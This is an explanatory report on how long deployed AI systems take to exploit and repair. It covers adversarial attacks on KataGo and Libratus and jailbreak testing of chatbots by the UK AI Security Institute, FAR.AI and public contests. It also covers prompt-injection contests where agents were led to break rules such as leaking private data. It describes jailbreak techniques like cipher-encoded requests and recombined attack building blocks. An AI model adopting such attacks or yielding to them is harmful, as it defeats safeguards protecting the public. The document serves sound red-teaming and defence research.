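KataGo's years in public were a weaker test than their length suggests, because few of its users were trying to break it. Most wanted a strong opponent or an analysis of their own games. Rings of this kind almost never arise by chance, and building one on purpose looks like a terrible idea for most of the game. A player who tried it would fall far behind and see KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning climb above 99%. Most people would presumably have given up before move 189. Millions of ordinary games could therefore include very few real attempts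 at this exploit.

The passing weakness is an even clearer case, because finding it required no machine learning. Wang and colleagues wrote some very simple strategies by hand for comparison, including one that placed stones at random around the edge of the board. Playing White, this strategy won 45% of its games when KataGo played without look-ahead. It failed once KataGo examined even four positions a move, which is probably why nobody had come across the weakness before.

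Researchers can measure how much a search is likely to miss by testing it in games small enough for an exact answer. Timbers and colleagues compared their learned attacker with an older method, designed by hand for poker, on simple strategies whose exploitability they could calculate. Against a player who always calls (matches the other player's bet), the learned attacker found only 69% of the possible gain, while the older method found 99%. Against a player who acts at random, the learned attacker found 99% and the older method 65%. So when one kind of search finds nothing, trying a different kind is probably better than running the same one for longer.

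Training sometimes makes a program harder to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tests Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In a small three-player version of the game, trained attackers earned about 1.0 units a round against a Solly with 10,000 training steps, but only about 0.25 against versions with much more training. This is better evidence of real improvement than AlphaZero's results in chess, because the attackers were still making a profit and so had something to learn from.

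### Searchers that need fewer games

An adversary who can only play the system in public cannot match the ring attacker's million games, because each attempt takes time and may attract attention. Some newer programs learn about an opponent while playing it. *StratFormer* (2026) describes a poker program that gained by adapting to 8 of 12 opponents, and gained most against those with the largest flaws. It did badly against one that called too often, apparently because it kept bluffing a player who rarely folded. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes another that learns from earlier hands. Both papers used deliberately flawed opponents, such as a "maniac" that bets far too aggressively, so their results are little guide to how such programs would do against a subtle flaw like KataGo's.

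AI agents that write code are a more general kind of searcher. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve language models to work out how hidden game-playing programs made their decisions. The 75 targets played five games, including poker and a version of Snake. In each of five rounds, a model watched its target play 20 games and could write up to five opponents to provoke revealing behaviour. It then wrote a program to imitate the target's choices. The best model closed 72% of the gap between a basic starter program and the target's behaviour, and the weakest closed 34%. A run cost about $0.06 to $13, depending on the model.

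Stronger targets were no harder to copy. The correlation between a target's playing strength and the difficulty of copying it was only 0.10, although all the targets came from the top of their leagues, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

Rahmani and colleagues then had five models write programs to beat 20 of the targets. They gave the model only the rules of the game in some runs, the reconstructed code in others, and the target's real code in the rest. Every model won more often with the reconstruction than with the rules alone, and most often with the real code. But the strong models found competitive strategies from the rules alone after a few rounds of play, while the weak ones never caught up. Keeping a system's code secret may therefore hold back weak adversaries much more than strong ones.

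These runs averaged about 150 games each, compared with a million for the ring attacker. The numbers aren't directly comparable. The targets here were fixed programs of at most a few hundred lines, and a model can work out the rules in such a program far more easily than it can find a blind spot in a large neural network. In ordinary software, AI agents can already defeat opponents that respond to them. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports that an AI attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which an AI defender had changed the code.

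Language models can also produce tactics that nobody gave them. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) describes a system in which a model repeatedly rewrites programs for a naval game of capture the flag, giving extra weight to the opponents that are hardest to beat. The resulting programs looked several moves ahead and adjusted course to intercept opponents, which none of the starting programs did. They won 61.7% of their games against opponents they had not played before. Their tactics are written as code, so people can read and copy them directly. Pelrine had to work out the ring trick from game records, because the attacker's network contained no description of it.

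## What happens after an exploit is patched

An owner can check whether a repair stops a known exploit by trying the exploit again. Predicting how long the repair will last is much harder, because adversaries who lose one exploit usually start looking for another. Game-playing programs again provide the clearest records. Four professionals spent 20 days looking for lasting weaknesses in a poker program that changed every night, and they lost heavily. KataGo's developers repaired their program several times, but researchers beat it again each time.

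### Libratus and its nightly repairs

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em is two-player poker with up to four rounds of betting per hand. A player can bet any whole number of dollars up to everything they have, which in this match was $20,000 at the start of each hand. This gives the game about 10^161 decision points, far too many to work out a strategy for each. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University therefore gave their program, Libratus, a prepared strategy that covered only some bet sizes.

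*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes a weakness in how Libratus handled unfamiliar bet sizes. If an opponent bet $101 early in a hand, Libratus rounded it to $100 and gave the reply it had prepared for that size. An error that small hardly matters, but the right reply to $150 may differ considerably from the right replies to $100 and $200. A player who found a badly covered size could therefore profit by betting it repeatedly. In a small version of poker where exploitability could be calculated exactly, a program that rounded unfamiliar bets could lose 1.465 big blinds per hand. (The big blind is a compulsory bet, here $100, that poker players use as a unit.) Calculating a new reply to each unfamiliar bet cut that to 0.119. Libratus did this in the later rounds of a hand, but it usually relied on its prepared strategy in the first two.

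Libratus played four specialists in this form of poker at a Pittsburgh casino from 11 to 30 January 2017. The professionals pooled what they learned. Spice and Allen (2017), in *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*, report that they shared notes and tips each day, looking for weaknesses that all four could exploit. Play ran from 11 a.m. until after 8 p.m., which left the program's makers most of the night for repairs:

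1. Libratus looked at which bet sizes the professionals had used most in the first betting round, and how far each was from the nearest size in its prepared strategy. A popular size that was far from any prepared one got priority.
2. A supercomputer calculated how to play after the chosen bets. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, it worked on the top three holes each night.
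3. In the morning, Libratus added the new sizes for which the calculation had settled on an answer.

Libratus calculated the new replies by looking for an equilibrium, so they did not depend on guesses about the professionals' habits. Most poker programs that learn during a match instead try to exploit their opponents' mistakes. According to Carnegie Mellon University, this leaves them open to exploitation if the opponents change strategy. Brown and Sandholm write that their fixes work against all opponents. They allowed one riskier kind of fix that assumed the opponent would always choose the new bet size, but Libratus used it only against someone who chose that size most of the time.

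The poker AI Libratus beat professional players by $1,766,250 in chips over 120,000 hands, or 0.147 big blinds per hand. Jimmy Chou, one of the professionals, said that whenever they found a weakness, "it learns from us and the weakness disappears the next day".

The chip counts fit this account, but only loosely. After nine days and 49,240 hands, Libratus led by $459,154, or about 93 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Over the remaining hands, it won about 185 thousandths per hand. If the professionals had been learning faster than Libratus was improving, its win rate should have fallen. But luck matters so much in poker that a difference this large could easily be chance.

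It is also unclear how much the nightly repairs contributed. Libratus's prepared strategy alone lost narrowly to the best poker program of 2016. With live calculation but no overnight repairs, Libratus beat the same program by 63 thousandths of a big blind per hand, so it might have beaten the professionals without repairs too. Sandholm said that the professionals began to bet more aggressively early in the hand, presumably to avoid the later rounds, where the live calculation was strongest. That would have moved more of the play into the part of the game that Libratus was repairing each night.

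### OpenAI's repair of its Dota bot

After Pajkatt's win on the evening of Monday 7 August 2017, OpenAI let its one-on-one Dota 2 bot buy an early magic wand in training, so that it would meet the item in self-play. By Thursday, Sumail noticed that the bot had learned to cast its raze spells from where the enemy could not see it. OpenAI's team discovered that this was useful because a spell cast out of sight does not charge the enemy's wand. The bot probably picked up the habit by playing against wands. If so, it had learned a general answer to the item, not just to Pajkatt's use of it.

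An update can also appear to break something else, as happened that week. At about 1 p.m. on Wednesday, the newest version was losing a lot of health at the start of each game because it was trying to bait its opponent into attacking, a strategy it had picked up in self-play. The rest of its play was excellent, so OpenAI used Monday's bot for the opening and the new version for everything after that. The team finished twenty minutes before Arteezy arrived for his match. Further training later solved the problem.

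OpenAI did not fix the three kinds of exploit that visitors found that week. It expected it could fix them the same way it had fixed the wand exploit, but it was moving on to the five-on-five game, where it wanted a system that could handle strange situations without a separate fix for each. Nobody seems to have seriously tried the wand exploit again after the fix, so it is unknown how long the fix would have lasted.

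### KataGo's repairs and the attacks that followed

Wang and colleagues ended the first attack on KataGo with a fixed rule against early passing. KataGo could pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside territory that was certainly its own. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly, since the version with it won 461 of 1,000 games against the version without it. The repair lasted because an adversary, however long it trains, cannot trick a program into a move that the program is unable to make. But the rule covered only passing, so KataGo remained vulnerable to the ring attack.

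There was no such simple rule against rings, so KataGo's developer, David Wu, spent hours choosing positions from the ring attacker's games and adding near-duplicates with more or fewer empty points beside the ring. From mid-December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from these positions. By May 2023, the original ring attacker won none of 400 games against KataGo when it examined 1,600 positions per move.

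Wang and colleagues then resumed training the attacker, this time against the repaired networks. After 1,155 more GPU-days, about half of what the original attack had taken, the attacker won 47% of its games against the May 2023 network when that network searched 4,096 positions per move. It still built rings, but along the side of the board instead of in the corner.

After the repair, the attack required more compute. Wang and colleagues estimated that the new attacker would need about 10,000 GPU-days to pass 90%, more than four times what the original had needed to reach 97%. They made this estimate by eye, from a curve that was still rising when they stopped for a conference deadline.

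Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise on two later networks:

| KataGo network | Attack | Extra GPU-days | Attacker's win rate (positions KataGo examined per move) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | ring at the side | 1,155 | 47% (4,096); 18% (100,000) |
| December 2023 | ring with a nearly fixed interior | 1,098 | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) |
| December 2023 | gift | 1,697 | 91% (512) |
| May 2024 | larger, oblong ring | 293 | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) |

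The gift attack, which was new, leads KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. KataGo then needs to take one stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier board position, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives a list of the moves that this rule forbids. The repairs probably did not create the weakness, because Wu found that older networks also misjudged such positions.

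In February 2024, Wu added positions from both December attacks to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the ring attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3% and the gift attacker's from 91% to 0%. Another 293 GPU-days of attacker training then produced the larger-ring attack.

Differences between the attackers may explain the 293 GPU-days, so the figure is not evidence that KataGo was becoming easier to beat. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the December ring attacker learned slowly because it had a long training schedule and had settled on a narrow version of the trick that was hard to improve. The May 2024 attacker also had a head start, since it continued training from the attacker that had beaten the May 2023 network. Adversaries who keep their old attack programs can build on them after each repair.

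Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the type of network caused the vulnerability. KataGo used a convolutional network, which mostly combines information from neighbouring points on the board, so they trained a Go program built on a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A retrained ring attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 positions a move. Even the original attacker, which had not trained against this program, won 2.5% of its games at 512 positions. The transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training, so a larger one might do better.

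*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines both designs and tests the result against the original ring attacker. Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid as more robust than an ordinary network but still vulnerable to ring positions. In 2026 KataGo released a transformer network. AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights since switching to it. That is an improvement in ordinary play, and a new attacker trained against the network would be a much better test of its resistance to exploits.

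### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Wu used attack positions sparingly because he did not want to weaken KataGo's normal play. Tseng and colleagues trained against attacks much more heavily, starting with the 2022 network and the original ring attacker. In each of nine rounds, they trained the defender until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the repaired defender. The defender played the attacker in 18% of its training games and itself in the rest.

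Each repaired version learned to win more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had just trained on, provided it examined 256 positions a move. It also beat the earlier attackers, so the repairs did not undo one another. But it rarely won every game, even though the attackers played Go very badly. And attackers trained against the final defender could still beat it:

| Attacker | Training compute, as a share of the defender's | Win rate (positions the defender examined per move) |
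|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round attacker | 26% | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) |
| New attacker, from an early version that did not use rings | 5% | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) |
| New attacker, from the original ring attacker | 9% | 91% (512); 5% (4,096) |

Examining 512 positions a move is enough for superhuman play, so 81% is a bad result for the defence. The 4% is encouraging, but the project's page *Iterated adversarial training* is too generous in calling the defender "easily attacked until it uses high amounts of search", because the ninth-round attacker still won 42% of games when the defender examined 65,536 positions a move.

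That attacker had an advantage over the two new ones because it descended from attackers that had trained against every earlier version of the defender. Real adversaries would have the same advantage if the owner released each repaired version to the public. Someone who encountered only the latest version would be more like the new attackers. Tseng and colleagues also caution that training progress is hard to predict. The new attackers might have improved abruptly with more training, as the original ring attacker did.

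The 5% figure counts all of the defender's training. The new attacker used 1,401 GPU-days and the defender used 28,296, but about 21,700 of the defender's went into teaching KataGo to play Go in the first place. The defence itself took about 6,600, including the attackers that the defender practised against, and the new attacker used about 21% as much. The 21% figure is more useful to an owner deciding whether to pay for further repairs, because the original program costs the same either way.

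Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times as many as the 282 spent training the defenders. This difference favors an owner who has already seen an attack, because a repair took 31 GPU-days on average and the next attack took 568. If adversaries have to spend compute on every new attack and the owner can quickly obtain examples of it, repeated repairs may wear the adversaries down.

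An owner who wants to repair the system before anyone exploits it has to spend compute on finding the attacks as well as on the repair. In this case, finding attacks took thousands of GPU-days, and the next adversary still found another. The ratio of 18 is also an average that depends on when the researchers stopped each run. The second new attacker needed only 211 GPU-days beyond the original ring attacker's training to win 91% of its games at 512 positions.

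The biggest problem is that the defender learned little from each example. Every attacker in the nine rounds used a ring. The rings varied in size, position on the board and the stones inside them, but a person who knew how to beat one version would almost certainly have beaten them all. The network apparently treated each variation as a partly new problem. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually solve this, which would require a much more efficient way to produce them. They also suggest updating the defender while adversaries are still learning.

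### Why Libratus's repairs seemed to hold

Libratus updated itself in roughly that way, but its weaknesses were easier to repair than KataGo's because bet sizes lie along a line. Once Libratus had a sound reply to $150, it could use the same reply for $140 or $160 without much error, so each repair also covered neighbouring bets. In Go, KataGo's network may process two rings quite differently even if they look alike to a person, and nobody knows how well training on one position will generalize to others.

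The replies were different in kind, too. Libratus calculated what to do against an opponent who might respond in any way. KataGo practised on particular positions and adjusted its network until it handled them better. No calculation established that it would also handle positions it had not seen. (Libratus had no complete guarantee either, since its calculations still simplified the game.)

Libratus also faced much weaker adversaries. The four professionals played about 6,000 hands a day between them and had no copy to practise on, whereas the ring attacker played about a million games against KataGo. Luck also obscured the professionals' results. Judging by the statistics for the whole match, chance would typically shift one day's result by about 180 thousandths of a big blind per hand, more than Libratus's average winning margin. The professionals could study how Libratus replied to particular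 bets, but they could hardly judge from a single day's winnings whether a new trick worked, and Libratus might have fixed the hole by the next morning. It also varied its bet sizes from hand to hand in the later rounds, which gave them even less to learn from.

KataGo's networks, by contrast, are free to download. Researchers could train against one frozen version for as long as their resources allowed, even after newer versions came out.

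All of these differences favoured Libratus, so we can't tell from the comparison which mattered most. Nightly repairs were good enough against four experts for 20 days. But if Brown and Sandholm had then frozen Libratus and let anyone train a program to attack it, the attackers might have found serious holes.

### Repairing the safeguards of language models

Companies that run chatbots can change them quickly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI, found a way to hijack ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for its users. The attack combined ordinary software flaws with misleading instructions to the AI, and it worked about half the time. OpenAI states that it fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI had reported the attack straight away. If a hostile attacker had found it instead, OpenAI could have taken much longer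 to discover the attack than to fix it.

An owner who notices an attack may need only a few examples to block it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to give harmful answers it would normally refuse. They took one successful example of each of six known jailbreaking methods, had a language model write 1,000 imitations per method, and used these to retrain a filter that checks prompts before they reach the chatbot. The same methods then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. The filter blocked hardly any more harmless requests than before, though the researchers drew the harmless requests for training and testing from the same collection.

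Peng and colleagues also tested a variant of each method that the filter had not been trained on. For example, one method hid requests with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, and its variant used Morse code. The repair cut the variants' success rate more than 15-fold. It generalised better than KataGo's repair, but the test was easier because the researchers chose the variants in advance, while KataGo's attackers trained against the repaired network until they found an attack that worked.

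Many tests of safeguards have this limitation. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a filter that trains continuously against an attacker that keeps developing new methods. The filter caught 95.0% of unsafe prompts on average across nine collections, but these were benchmark tests, not a new search for attacks on the finished filter. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) warns that a filter can do well on fixed collections and still miss threats that appear later. The filter it describes works much more like Libratus. It monitors live traffic for new kinds of jailbreak or harmful request and starts a round of repair when it confirms one. It went through six such rounds.

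*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) provides stronger evidence because it reports new attacks on a model that had already trained against an attacker. Two automated methods that keep rewriting a readable prompt until it works succeeded 7% and 10% of the time, compared with 45% and 49% against the original model. A third method, which uses the model's parameters to find a string of text that makes it comply, still succeeded 25% of the time, down from 62%, and a rival defence did slightly better against it. The training had focused on readable prompts and helped most against those.

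Human experts are probably harder to stop. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, as relayed by the security company Penligent, the UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked across a wide range of hacking requests in every round of testing before the launch. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks the institute reported, but the institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones. This resembles the KataGo results, except that human experts found the attacks instead of a training run.

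*AutoDojo* (2026) argues that "the attacker always moves last" in prompt injection, in which an adversary hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Its attack program rewrites the hidden instructions until they get past the defence in place. If the owner trains a detector on those attacks, the adversary can run the program again. The defences that held up best restricted where an agent may get the details of an action, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. For instance, a stranger's email could not supply the account number for a payment.

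Like the ban on early passing, such a restriction does not depend on recognising each new version of an attack, but it works only where the owner can specify in advance which actions are acceptable. It would be of little use for a chatbot whose harmful output is the answer itself, because a dangerous explanation and a harmless one can draw on the same sources.

Defences can also become targets. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI agents wrote attacks on robot software and repairs to it over eight rounds. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the attackers had begun to target the new defence itself. Similarly, in the nine-round KataGo experiment, one of the new attackers opened by passing several times. The defender could have won immediately by passing in reply, but a setting that stops KataGo from passing too readily prevented this, and the attacker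 used the rest of the game to build a ring.

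## Time to exploit for deployed AI outside games

A game has a winner, so it is easy to tell when somebody has beaten a game-playing program. With a chatbot, testers first have to decide what counts as beating it, because a single dangerous answer may be luck. The UK AI Security Institute looks for universal jailbreaks, which count as exploits because they work across a wide range of forbidden requests and produce answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

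### Expert hours

According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), its testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they tried. They needed 10 minutes of expert time to find a jailbreak that got one leading model to answer requests about biological misuse. For another leading model released six months later, they needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

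The time covers finding a method and making it work, but not the years the expert spent learning to do this. For the earlier model, it also excludes the time somebody else spent inventing the method, since the tester used one that was already public. No public method was good enough for the later model, so the tester had to invent one. Part of the 40-fold rise therefore comes from having to invent a method instead of looking one up. The owner still benefits, because adversaries can't look one up either. But if the new method leaked, the next person might need only minutes, as with the ring trick in Go.

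The public method succeeded on 98% of requests and the new one on 89%, so a tester who required 98% success on the later model might have needed even longer.

An outsider's times would also differ from the Institute's, because its staff had help from OpenAI. For tests of the biological safeguards on its products, OpenAI gave them prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. The staff could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, which helped them see why an attempt had failed. OpenAI also switched off certain protections and enforcement measures during testing so that they could study the parts separately. An ordinary user would have had to guess how the safeguards worked, and might have lost their account while trying. The Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than seven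 hours.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the Institute, Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says that whenever defenders made progress, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks. The testers who spent seven hours on the later model were probably more skilled than they had been six months before. If so, the safeguards improved by more than the measured times suggest.

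The 40-fold rise comes from one pair of models and one heavily defended subject. Other comparisons by the Institute show how much the choice of model and subject matters:

| What differed | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Maker (recent models, same type of request) | 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Type of request (same model) | 10 minutes, for other harmful requests | about 5 hours, for biological misuse |
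| Access to the model | 20 minutes, with downloadable parameters | about 5 hours, with a well-defended closed model |

The differences between makers mostly reflect how much each company has spent on building and testing defences, and which of its products get the best ones. Companies also concentrate on particular dangers, so a separate model that monitors conversations for biological misuse won't stop a request for help with fraud. Some subjects are also easier to protect because few people have an innocent reason to ask about them, so the company can block requests without annoying many customers. Even within a protected subject, the testers found harmful requests that a model answered without a jailbreak, which makes the time to first exploit zero for those requests.

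Models whose parameters anyone can download are the hardest to defend. A user can cheaply train away the refusals and disable any monitoring, and the maker can't repair copies that are already on other people's computers.

The Institute found little sign that more capable models resist attacks better, even though they might be expected to understand what the attacker is doing. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. An owner therefore can't assume the next model will be safer just because it is more capable.

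### Dollars and chip-hours

The newest comparable figures are in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested four leading models. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, wrote software to recombine them and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Then they calculated how much an attacker with the same software would have to spend to find one.

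A jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested cost $58, and one for hacking alone cost $24. A universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. By that estimate, the strongest models cost at least 240 times as much to jailbreak as the weakest, a wider gap than any in the Institute's hours.

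These prices are for an unskilled attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They leave out the cost of writing it, although some of the building blocks came from public forums and would take about fifteen minutes to find with a search engine. A skilled attacker would do better. For some models, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. FAR.AI also held some attacks back and says that a model that survived the test may still be vulnerable to others. For example, recombining old tricks failed against GPT-5.6, but the UK Institute's experts had succeeded before its launch by looking for new ones.

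AI companies now run very large automated searches for jailbreaks. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. That is about 29,000 GPU-days, compared with about 16,000 GPU-days on slower chips to train KataGo. For a later model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports about 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of the search, counting only the computation by the model under attack and not by the programs attacking it.

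Such figures measure the total computing used in a search, which may be far more than it took to find the first exploit. The Astra search found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI then blocked. The 200,000 GPU-hours is the total for that part of the search, and the first jailbreak might have turned up in the first hour. OpenAI's search programs could also read Astra's private reasoning and the rules its safeguards apply, so an outsider would probably need more computing to find the same jailbreaks.

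Four private companies also tried to jailbreak Astra for OpenAI, with feedback on which safeguard layer had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which were that it unlock behaviour the safeguards should block and leave the model able to do the work well. This is encouraging, but without the number of hours or attempts, it doesn't establish a minimum time an adversary would need.

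In a different test, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, sent Astra biological requests that it thought a model should refuse. Astra refused 82.9% of them, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered the other 17% without a jailbreak. Some of those answers may have been fairly harmless. SecureBio noted in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that such answers vary a lot in risk, and its list of requests may not match OpenAI's policy on what to refuse. If these answers count as failures, an adversary needed no time to exploit Astra, even though it outlasted four professional teams.

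### Two days after a release

Adversaries outside a testing programme start when the product is released, and calendar time is often the only measure of their effort that anyone records. Fable 5 is an example with known dates. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 with safeguards against its use for hacking. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, relays reports that Amazon's researchers used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks from the model. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with senior US officials on Thursday 11 June, two days after the release.

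According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it disabled the model for everybody. It restored access on 1 July with a new system for detecting and blocking jailbreak attempts.

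On these dates, the time to first exploit was at most two days if Amazon's researchers started at the release. They may have started earlier, since Amazon also sells access to Anthropic's models. The repair took at least 20 days from Jassy's warning, but most chatbot repairs should be quicker because this one included negotiations with the government. Adversaries could use the jailbreak for three or four days at most, because Anthropic had taken the model offline. Withdrawing a system ends the exposure long before the repair is ready, but it leaves every customer without the system.

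It is unclear whether Amazon's jailbreak counts as an exploit. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and argued that other public models would have given as much help. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had read Amazon's findings and thought the government had reacted far more strongly than they warranted. Nobody has published a success rate across many requests, which would be needed to compare Amazon's jailbreak with those of FAR.AI or the UK Institute.

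Fable 5 was jailbroken within two days, but it also withstood a $14,000 search by FAR.AI. These results are compatible. FAR.AI published its test four weeks after the repaired model came out, so it probably attacked that version, and it required a jailbreak to work on three quarters of requests. Anthropic has since pointed out that the industry has no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak, and proposed one. Until companies and governments agree on a scale, whoever reports a "time to first jailbreak" will decide what counts as a jailbreak.

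### Public contests

Contests are the most similar to the Arena that OpenAI held for its Dota 2 bots. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its Claude chatbot with new filters on its inputs and outputs. To win, a participant had to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part, spending an estimated 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges.

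It took five days for anyone to get past the system on all eight levels. Four people had done so by the time the contest closed after a week. Only one used a single universal jailbreak throughout, and another came close. The other two used different jailbreaks for different questions, which would be inconvenient for an adversary who needed help with a long project.

Anthropic had earlier run a private contest against a prototype, in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months and found no universal jailbreak. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. This strictness may explain much of the difference between the contests, since a stricter filter also blocks more attacks.

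*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Zou and colleagues, describes the largest contest of 2025, in which the security company Gray Swan, the UK Institute and others let the public attack 22 AI agents in 44 scenarios. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get the agents to break their rules, for example by revealing private data. More than 60,000 succeeded, about one in 30. When the organisers replayed the better attacks against a range of models, nearly all the models broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

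Agents have improved since then. In 2026 Gray Swan assembled 1,810 attacks from its more recent contests and tried them on OpenAI's models. OpenAI reports an estimated 27.0% chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, and an 8.5% chance against GPT-6 Astra. This measure is useful because an adversary who can try 15 times needs only one success. If an agent fails to resist 1% of attempts, 100 attempts give an adversary a 63% chance of at least one success.

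Replaying old attacks can make a new model look more robust than it is, though. OpenAI has another set of jailbreak prompts, machine-generated to defeat its earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 10.3% of those about severe biological dangers, and Astra resisted 98.2%. Since the prompts were designed to beat models like Sol, the comparison exaggerates how much harder Astra would be to exploit for an adversary who develops new attacks. To limit this problem, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking program that it had not used in Astra's training. It also tested Astra against attackers that could adapt over several turns of a conversation, and Astra resisted them better than earlier models did.

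### Why the units don't convert

The first win in Anthropic's contest took five days, up to 300,000 exchanges and up to 3,700 hours of work. (The last two figures are totals for the whole contest, so the first win may have taken a little less.) Participants made about 80 exchanges an hour. As a tentative conversion, the UK Institute's seven-hour jailbreak would have taken some 570 attempts at that rate, and the contest would have taken about 500 times as much work.

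Neither number is very informative. The Institute's experts could see inside the safeguards and learned more from each attempt than a member of the public who saw only a refusal. Many of the 339 participants presumably repeated one another's failures, so their total hours aren't comparable to the same number of hours from one expert. The systems also differed. An expert with a program that writes and sends prompts can make thousands of attempts in an hour, so expert hours can fall while attempts increase. In February 2026, the Institute announced a method of this kind that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

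Days since release are even harder to convert. Fable 5 lasted two days, which might represent one afternoon's work at Amazon or thousands of hours by people around the world who never reported what they found. Converting days into attempts requires assuming how many adversaries there were and how often each tried. Converting attempts into expert hours also requires assuming how fast they worked, how much they learned from each attempt and whether they shared it. Either conversion could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

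Times to exploit are comparable only if they also use the same definition of success. In the agent contest, one in 30 attempts worked, which at 80 attempts an hour would be a success every 22 minutes. A success there meant breaking one rule in one scenario, so comparing the 22 minutes with the Institute's seven hours does not show that agents are 19 times easier to exploit than chatbots.

### A camera, some cars and a theft

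There are far fewer records for physical systems. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, gives the best-known account in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA, the US military's research agency, was developing a camera system to recognise people. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of it while engineers improved the software. The engineers then put the system in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged the Marines to reach and touch it undetected, and all eight succeeded that day.

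The Marines had no access to the software and needed no technical skill. They used ordinary objects and odd ways of moving that the engineers had never shown the system. Unlike most adversaries, they had spent six days providing its training data and knew exactly what it had been trained on. Scharre heard the story from a DARPA official, so it is an anecdote, not a published experiment. Eight attempts are also very few, especially since some of the Marines moved together. Even if the attempts had been independent, a system that detected a quarter of such tricks would have missed all eight about one time in ten, though that detection rate would still be dismal for a sentry.

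In July 2023, Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco protest group opposed to driverless taxis, began to publicise that placing a traffic cone on a taxi's hood would stop it. The car stayed where it was until somebody removed the cone. This worked on cars from both companies operating there, Waymo and Cruise. One person could do it in a few seconds, with no more knowledge than anyone could pick up by watching the cars in the street.

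The exploit became public about 13 months after Cruise began selling driverless rides in the city in June 2022. That delay is weak evidence of how hard the exploit was to find. Most people who met the cars wanted a ride or wanted to get past, and nobody seems to have counted how many tried to stop one or how often they failed. The number of attempts may have been tiny, as it was with rings in Go. Once the protesters had posted their videos, anyone with a cone could copy them, so the spread time was probably no more than days.

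The cars were arguably right to stop, because driving on with an unknown object on the hood would endanger everyone nearby. The protesters exploited this sensible precaution. The weakness is hard to fix safely in software, because a car that ignores cones may also ignore something that matters. Sending an employee to remove the cone is slow, but it can't introduce a new vulnerability.

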